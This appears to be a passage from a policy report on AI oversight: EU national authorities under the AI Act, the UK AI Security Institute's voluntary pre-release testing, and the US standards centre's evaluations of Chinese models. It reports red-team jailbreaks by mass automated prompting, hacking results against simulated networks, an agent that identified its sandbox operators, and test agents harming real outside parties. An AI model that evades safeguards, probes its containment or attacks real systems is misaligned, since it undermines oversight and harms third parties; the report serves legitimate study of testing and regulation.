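Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In September 2025, ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* counted seven countries that had appointed a regulator: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission's list of single points of contact had eight entries in March 2026, according to Marcelin.

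By November 2026, 11 countries had finished choosing their authorities. The other 16 were 15 months past the deadline, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report of a Politico story. Ten had made a provisional choice that still needed formal approval, while Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no authority. Progress has clearly been slow, although these counts do not all measure quite the same thing.

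Naming an authority is also much easier than staffing one, so some of the 11 may have an authority with little money and few staff. Article 70 requires countries to report their authorities' money and staff to the Commission every two years, starting in August 2025, but nobody appears to have published the totals.

The law firm CMS says in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the member states complied with their duty to notify the Commission, which does not fit the Commission's own count. CMS's total of around 2,000, an average of 74 per country, probably includes existing product safety bodies that would deal with AI only in products such as toys or lifts. Few of these bodies will ever employ an AI specialist.

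Governments knew they were late in naming their authorities. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland asked its partners to consider a German suggestion to allow more time, or to pause before the Commission took late countries to court. The Omnibus contains neither measure, but it cites the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules for everybody. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late countries.

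### Germany and Ireland

Germany chose one main authority, the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. It supervises most AI systems, coordinates other authorities and receives complaints. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI that banks and insurers use in regulated financial services. CMS notes that the draft law left many other authorities in place.

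Ireland spread the work much more widely. In September 2025 its government named 15 existing bodies, including the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission. It planned to set up a national AI office by August 2026 to coordinate them, serve as the single point of contact and give them shared technical expertise.

The German arrangement is easier for a job applicant with a complaint to understand, and it lets the Bundesnetzagentur build one team of reasonable size. But that team will have to learn about hiring, education and other fields the agency has never regulated. The Irish bodies already know their fields, and their arrangement resembles one in which a central unit serves sector regulators. The Irish arrangement will work only if the central office can hire good people. Otherwise, 15 bodies will be competing for the same few specialists.

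Ireland's authorities should avoid the workload that overwhelmed its data protection regulator, because the AI Office supervises the AI in the largest platforms. The Irish authorities will still have to help when the Office wants to inspect a building in Dublin.

Spain has tried a third design, a dedicated agency to supervise AI. It was among the first seven countries to be ready, but so were countries without such an agency.

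### Gaps, duplicated requests and uneven enforcement

Hungary is an example of a gap in enforcement. In 2025 it passed a law allowing facial recognition to monitor Pride events, which legal experts considered illegal under the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. More than a year later, Hungary still had no authority in place to enforce the Act. The AI Office could not take over, because its exclusive remit does not cover ordinary police systems. The Commission can take a member state to court, but that usually takes years. A working Hungarian authority would also have needed real independence, because it would have had to act against its own government.

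Member states that have not appointed their authorities also weaken the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a developer's chatbot of breaking the law can ask the Office, through its country's single point of contact, to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. A country without a single point of contact cannot use this procedure, and the Office loses a source of information about problems there.

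The clearest sign of a gap in oversight is a complaint that several authorities forward and none accepts. Another would be a country whose authorities never send the AI Office a request, although people there use the same chatbots as people elsewhere. The Office could publish the number of requests from each country without revealing anything confidential.

Two authorities are likely to request the same information when they supervise different companies that use the same system. In the law firm's case, the AI Office might ask the developer for the chatbot's records while the national authority asked the law firm, which would have to get them from the developer. The Omnibus reduces this problem by requiring the Office to send a copy of each information request to the authority in the country where the company receiving it, or that company's representative, is based, but the law firm may be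 in a different country.

The Commission may even have to ask for the same information twice. According to a recital in the Omnibus, information obtained under the AI Act can be used to enforce the Digital Services Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. This protects companies from officials who request documents under one law because they want them for another. But a platform that refuses can force two Commission teams to send separate requests for the same risk assessment. Officials can spot duplicate requests by comparing them, and companies have good reason to complain about them.

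Uneven enforcement is harder to detect. The AI Act has no lead authorities like the GDPR's, so a slow regulator in one country cannot hold up cases in all the others. It also means that a recruitment tool could be legal in Lisbon and banned in Berlin until the Commission settles the matter. Other signs of uneven enforcement would be very different fines for similar violations, or an authority that opens no cases for years. A country with no cases might have companies that comply, so it would help to compare how many complaints each authority received with how many it investigated.

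The Act is better at correcting an authority that does too much than one that does too little. If a country bans a system, other authorities can object and the Commission will decide, but they have no decision to object to if the country never investigates. The Board can urge that country to do more, and the Commission can take it to court, but neither can open an investigation in its place.

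## Testing without legal powers: the UK institute

Britain has avoided these boundary problems because its AI institute has no law to enforce. The institute tests an unreleased model only if the developer lets it, and in September 2026 Anthropic did not let it test one.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce on general-purpose models, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the science ministry with no separate legal status. Ministers could therefore change its name, tasks and department without asking Parliament, and have since changed all three.

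The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and more than 100 by mid-2026. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institute's first published results, also from May 2024, covered five models that were already public, so the tests came too late to affect their release. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that basic tricks got past the safeguards of all five, and that some gave harmful answers without any tricks. The models managed basic and intermediate hacking exercises. They could not finish long tasks without human help, because they failed to correct early mistakes or treated steps as complete when they were not.

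The institute largely kept its remit when it was renamed in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work would stay the same, and Hogarth said in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* that it had concentrated on security from the start. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The team's work includes AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The department also announced closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

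The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, no longer studies bias or freedom of speech. It still studies loss of control, although its new name suggests a focus on espionage and hacking. It also studies whether models can do AI research alone and how they might influence people's views. Regulators are now responsible for cases such as a model treating job applicants unfairly.

### How the institute tests a model

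The institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This list does not include Meta or xAI.

The two sides then have to agree how much of the model the testers will see. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from a British defence think tank, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers all use the same terms for the level of access (black-box, grey-box and white-box). In cyber tests, the institute can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. This lets the testers learn what the model could do for somebody who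 had got round the filters, whereas a failed attack with the filters on may show only that a filter worked.

The institute tests for cyber misuse in two ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden data. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, an AI agent must carry out a long series of such steps by itself. For biology and chemistry, the 2024 tests compared models' answers to scientific questions with those of people with doctorates.

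A separate "red team" attacks the safeguards. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four team members trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused when they asked directly, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT.

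Loss of control is harder to test because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test, so good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its methods for checking whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A week earlier it had reported putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and taking steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

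The institute built its own evaluation software, Inspect, which gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* announced that anyone, including developers and other governments, could use it free of charge from May 2024. This lets outsiders repeat a test if they have the tasks and access to the model, and lets developers practise for tests.

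When the red team finds a vulnerability, it tells the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had evaluated over 30 models by late 2025, but until then had shared its results mainly with companies and the rest of government.

### From apprentice tasks to whole networks

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models succeeded at hacking tasks an apprentice could do just over 10 per cent of the time on average in early 2024, and 50 per cent by the end of 2025.

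Four months later the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. The earlier figure of 50 per cent was an average over several models on much easier tasks, so comparing the two directly would understate the progress.

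More worryingly, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack takes 32 steps, and no earlier model had completed them all. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test showed what the model could do to a badly protected company. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field already moving fast.

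In May 2026 the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the new version completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing evidence of improvement than the rise from three successes to six on the first range. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a rise that large more than one time in ten.

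These tests also forced the institute to revise its forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

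Testing models at full strength has its own dangers. In July 2026 the institute ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In its *Incident Report*, the AI Security Institute admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason each time it grants internet access and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

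### What agreement makes possible

Developers let the institute switch off safeguards that they would never switch off for a customer, and they would probably be warier if the findings could be used as evidence against them. Nobody can prove this from the British record, because the UK has never tried testing with legal powers. The EU's new powers may soon provide a comparison, if developers show the UK institute things that the EU AI Office has to request in writing.

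Testing by agreement is also fast. The institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, whereas a developer facing an EU fine has 21 days just to reply.

Because the UK institute does not punish anyone, it can also report conclusions that it could not prove in court. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's wording, "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", which would hardly be enough for a regulator to fine anyone. Burnham read the conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, so the warning reached the top of government even though the institute had no legal power to enforce it.

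It is harder to establish how much the testing improves the models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) credits the institute with helping companies fix weaknesses before wide use, and the red team's leader gives the same account. This fits the change from 2024, when basic tricks defeated all five models tested, to 2026, when specialists needed six hours to defeat one. But developers also have strong reasons to improve their safeguards and employ their own red teams, so the institute probably deserves only part of the credit.

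Narayan defended the arrangement before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The institute would find risks before release and help companies reduce them, while existing regulators would enforce the law afterwards. He called this "an appropriate starting position".

### When the companies say no

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute, although American testers had seen it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

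Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American authorities had tested it first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

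Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, replied in a letter to Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute was in daily contact with developers, including Anthropic. His first point answers the suspicion that Anthropic had singled out the British, but it leaves the institute no better informed about the model.

The institute regained access on 12 October, when Narayan announced that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph, and that he said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be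 "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

This episode partly supports the critics of voluntary testing who cite it. It shows that the institute can lose early access to models, its main advantage, for reasons unrelated to its work. But a British law might not have helped, because Anthropic and OpenAI would then have faced a British order that conflicted with a White House request. Britain could have kept their products off its market, but it could not have made them hand over a model in California.

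The institute's inability to stop a release is a stronger argument for legislation, because it applies even when access is good. Its testers have found major gaps in every leading model they have examined, and the companies decided which gaps were serious enough to delay a launch. Developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the evidence showed that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

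Other British authorities cannot easily step in. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan in February which regulators could block a dangerous AI system before release, the only example that came to mind was a 2025 data law that sets conditions on automated decisions. That law would not cover a model that writes malware.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued as early as May 2024 that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for legal powers and for testing with sector regulators in the settings where people use AI. The UK institute had never offered to certify anything as safe, so the criticism applied to the government, which had no one who could do so.

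Parliament has also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute's staff and had waited almost two months for an answer. The date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The problem is minor, but Parliament has few other ways to learn about the institute's work when most test results are confidential.

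### Putting the institute, or a regulator, into law

ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, says that ministers promised the institute a statutory basis in their January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. When asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A minister gave much the same answer in May 2026 to an MP who had asked about existential risk (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). That answer is inadequate because regulation at the point of use would not cover a model that escapes its developer before anyone buys it.

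The phrase "statutory basis" covers several different reforms. The mildest would establish the institute by law, list its tasks and require it to report to Parliament. Ministers could then no longer drop a subject such as bias from its work just by announcing it, but companies could still refuse to give the institute access to their models.

A legal right of access would change that, at least for companies that want to sell in Britain. Parliament would have to decide what the right covered. eWEEK points out that a law could require tests of the model alone or of an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection, which can do much more damage.

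ControlAI would go further and turn the institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. That regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

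Keeping the two bodies apart is meant to protect the institute's relations with developers. But if the regulator can use the institute's findings against a company, developers will be as guarded with the institute as with the regulator. If it can't, the regulator will have to repeat the tests, and most of the people in government who know how to run them already work for the institute. A reasonable compromise would let the institute pass on findings of serious danger and keep the rest confidential. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious about timing. It says Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, and mentions interim powers for ministers as one option until then.

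The government's main objection to requiring tests by law is that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this argument in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* in early December 2026, in response to a call by Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, for developers to allow independent testing. Reynolds said that having "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having no regulation.

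The EU offers some evidence against Reynolds's warning. It has been able to demand access since August 2026, and the large American developers have not left. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a developer would lose much less by leaving Britain. Reynolds also fails to distinguish between two kinds of access. A company that wanted British customers would have to accept the law, whereas one that lends the institute an unreleased model could stop at any time. His warning is therefore much more persuasive about early testing than about sales.

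### How an outsider could tell whether it is working

Most of the evidence is confidential, but some is visible from outside, and the government could publish more without revealing any company's secrets.

- How many important new models the institute tests before release. Of the five models in the September 2026 reports, the only confirmed pre-release test was of GPT-6 Astra. Gaps among whole companies, such as Meta or xAI, matter as much as gaps among models.
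- How long the testers had, and with what access. A developer's statement that the institute "tested" its model means little if the testers had two days and could not switch off the filters.
- What the developer changed afterwards, and whether the institute tested the fix. A list of holes found and closed would be better evidence than any minister's speech.
- Who reveals a refusal. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. Companies would find it more awkward to say no if the institute announced every refusal itself.
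- Whether the institute publishes results that a developer would rather keep quiet, and does so while the model is still current.
- Whether a developer ever delays or withdraws a model because the institute objected. One public case of this would say more about voluntary testing than a hundred friendly evaluations.

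## Placing the work in a standards agency: the US centre

The American centre also tests models by agreement, but it belongs to NIST, which has set technical standards for American industry since 1901. NIST keeps the country's official time and, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), is widely credited with American standards for encryption, mobile phones and the internet. The centre has been part of NIST for three years and has had three names in that time. In 2026 the White House gave much of the responsibility for testing advanced models to other bodies, and it did not need permission from Congress to do this.

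### What NIST gives the centre

Companies are used to working with NIST because it writes standards with them and does not punish companies that ignore those standards. Its AI consortium started with about 200 members in 2024 and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium has published so little about its meetings that outsiders cannot tell what it has achieved. The centre's smaller partnerships look more useful. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed agreements with RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University and others that give the centre access to private benchmarks.

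NIST's standards become binding only when somebody else makes them so. In 2017, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which had been voluntary. The AI centre's work could gain influence in a similar way through government purchasing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes an agreement under which the centre helps the government's central purchasing agency work out how to evaluate AI systems for federal use. A department needs no enforcement power to refuse a product that evaluates badly, but its refusal doesn't address the risks of models the government never planned to buy.

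A standards agency also depends on people believing that its results are purely technical. In 2014 NIST removed a random number generator from its standards after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had built a weakness into it. NIST had recommended the generator for years, and some cryptographers were slow to trust the agency again. The episode is relevant because the NSA now has a leading role in testing AI.

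NIST has a firm basis in law, and in 2020 Congress told it to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. No act of Congress created the centre, so a commerce secretary can reorganise it at will but could not lawfully end all of NIST's work on AI.

### Three names and two missions

The AI Safety Institute, established in November 2023, had the job of assessing AI risks and publishing safety benchmarks, according to Investing News Network. Its May 2024 strategy set three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practices, and supporting the institutions working on them.

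President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived, but a month later Fortune (2025) wrote about reported firings at NIST and noted that neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head. Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, said he wanted a "light-touch" model in which the world would adopt American standards.

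The mission changed that June, when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among its examples, although the British institute still studies it. An AI agent that hacks a company would count as a cybersecurity risk, but a model that quietly sabotages its developer's safety research fits none of the three examples. The department also told CAISI to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems and track international competition.

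The centre's mission barely changed when it was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. The six tasks on its NIST page are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". Judging by the mission text alone, little happened to the centre in 2026.

One of the centre's six tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In practice this could mean arguing against the EU's AI Act. The task also gives the centre an interest in what its evaluations find, because a published finding that an American model is dangerous would help a foreign regulator make its case. There is no public evidence that this has changed an evaluation, but a government copying the arrangement should still give the task to its trade officials, who do not evaluate models.

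### Agreements with developers

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include all the leading developers.

In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This brought the number of companies with agreements to five, not including Meta. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

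Under these agreements the centre can test models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or no safeguards. According to NIST's presentation, the agreements can also waive a company's terms of service so that testers may try to break the model's safeguards. The centre reports the results to the company in confidence.

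Testing can take place in classified facilities, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. They meet in a task force called TRAINS, which the centre set up and chairs. In March 2026 its other members were the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the defence, energy and homeland security departments. The centre was therefore the government's main meeting point for AI testing, and the NSA was a participant. Three months later a presidential order more or less reversed the roles of the centre and the NSA.

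### Testing two Chinese models

The centre does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It checked its set-up by reproducing two scores Z.ai had reported. For comparison, it ran three American models with the developers' outer filters switched off.

The centre combines its results with a method from exam marking called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

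p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On the centre's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above a task's difficulty would solve it about 91 per cent of the time. With this method, the centre can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. But a single score does not show what a model is good and bad at, so the centre calculates a separate score for hacking.

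By these measures, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table gives some of the individual scores as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in Chrome's software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
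| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Fixing software faults (public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate these models. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 36 points behind on the private one. Some of the public problems may have been in its training data, or rewriting whole programs may be harder for it. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6, which a government would not have learned from the company's report alone.

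In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published jailbreaks. But it never refused when run as an agent to build working attacks step by step. That result is more worrying, since a real attacker would have little reason to announce a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Because its weights are public, anyone can remove its refusals altogether, so the tests measured only the easiest kind of misuse.

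The assessment was fair to the Chinese company. It reported, for example, that none of 31 published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar entries or documents. This is some reassurance that the centre's task of promoting American technology had not biased its testing.

The centre and the British institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, early enough to warn people before they could download the weights.

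The testers reused the Chrome test, which contains 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in this round. It never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also gave it ten attempts at the 32-step simulated company network that the British institute had used for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5.

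Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of the ten attempts. That is a weak result next to the best American models, but three months earlier, in April, only Mythos Preview had ever done it, and anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3. The score for Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on the Chrome test, and both institutes called the assessment preliminary.

### The order of 2 June 2026

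Trump's order on advanced AI, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put three other bodies in charge of testing the most capable models for hacking ability:

- **The Treasury** leads a clearing house where government and industry share and fix software flaws. It also helps to design the testing programme.
- **The NSA** runs much of the classified testing, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
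- **The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)** issues binding instructions to civilian agencies, helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools, and shares in designing the programme.

The three must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. The order does not mention the centre. The White House also did not name the centre as a participant when it announced the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

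Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The programme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence. The Congressional Research Service warns that the programme could miss important risks if developers don't take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, which may make companies feel less free to refuse a voluntary test.

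There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which knows more about hacking than NIST does and can use secret information about what real attackers are doing. But it also breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it has a use for software flaws that other people would rather fix. Its tests are also secret. The administration finished the testing framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was keeping the document confidential. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a result or even confirm that a test took place.

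Officials also told American companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption matters more for American open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, than for Chinese ones, whose developers were unlikely to volunteer and which the centre can download anyway.

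### Told to stop publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

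Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the centre continue its work alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that published tests help other researchers, and that the centre had warned American businesses away from DeepSeek's models by reporting on their security holes.

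CAISI (2026) published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 results six days later. This was part of what Budd wanted, though his letter may not have influenced it. The pause had either ended within six weeks or never covered Chinese models.

In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate". Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August that the latest reports left this out. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on propaganda or censorship. Khanna also asked why the centre had removed documents about its agreements with companies, and wanted answers by 1 September.

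The centre has put out draft guidance for comment since November, when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* stated that it had stopped publishing its research, so that statement is too broad. The more serious loss is public information about American models. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The summer 2026 reports include American models only for comparison with Chinese ones.

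### Staff and leadership

Chris Fall became director after the White House removed Collin Burns in April, and resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks. In November there was still no new director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was doing both jobs.

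In October the White House also planned to bring in three of the centre's senior staff to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had himself invited the two men to help run the centre.

AP reported that critics feared officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. As part of a cabinet department, the centre has only as much independence as the commerce secretary and the president allow, although AP calls it an independent division.

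### The Accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to put these steps into law.

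In early November the administration had still not said how it would check that the companies were keeping these promises, according to AP. The companies will presumably choose and pay their auditors, with the usual risk that the auditors will be lenient. The companies also agreed to meet to work out safety standards and best practices.

Writing those standards would be an obvious job for NIST. But as Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn told AP, it is unclear what government testing is for if the largest companies are hiring their own evaluators. One sensible answer would be for the centre to set the auditors' tests and repeat some of them without warning.

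On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

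The force has 120 days to recommend government action, including on standards and on how companies report hacks, according to TechRadar. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The White House can extend the force's work or hand it to another body, so the centre's role could grow again or disappear.

### California, New York and pre-emption

States have put duties on developers into law, which the federal government has avoided doing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency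 office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

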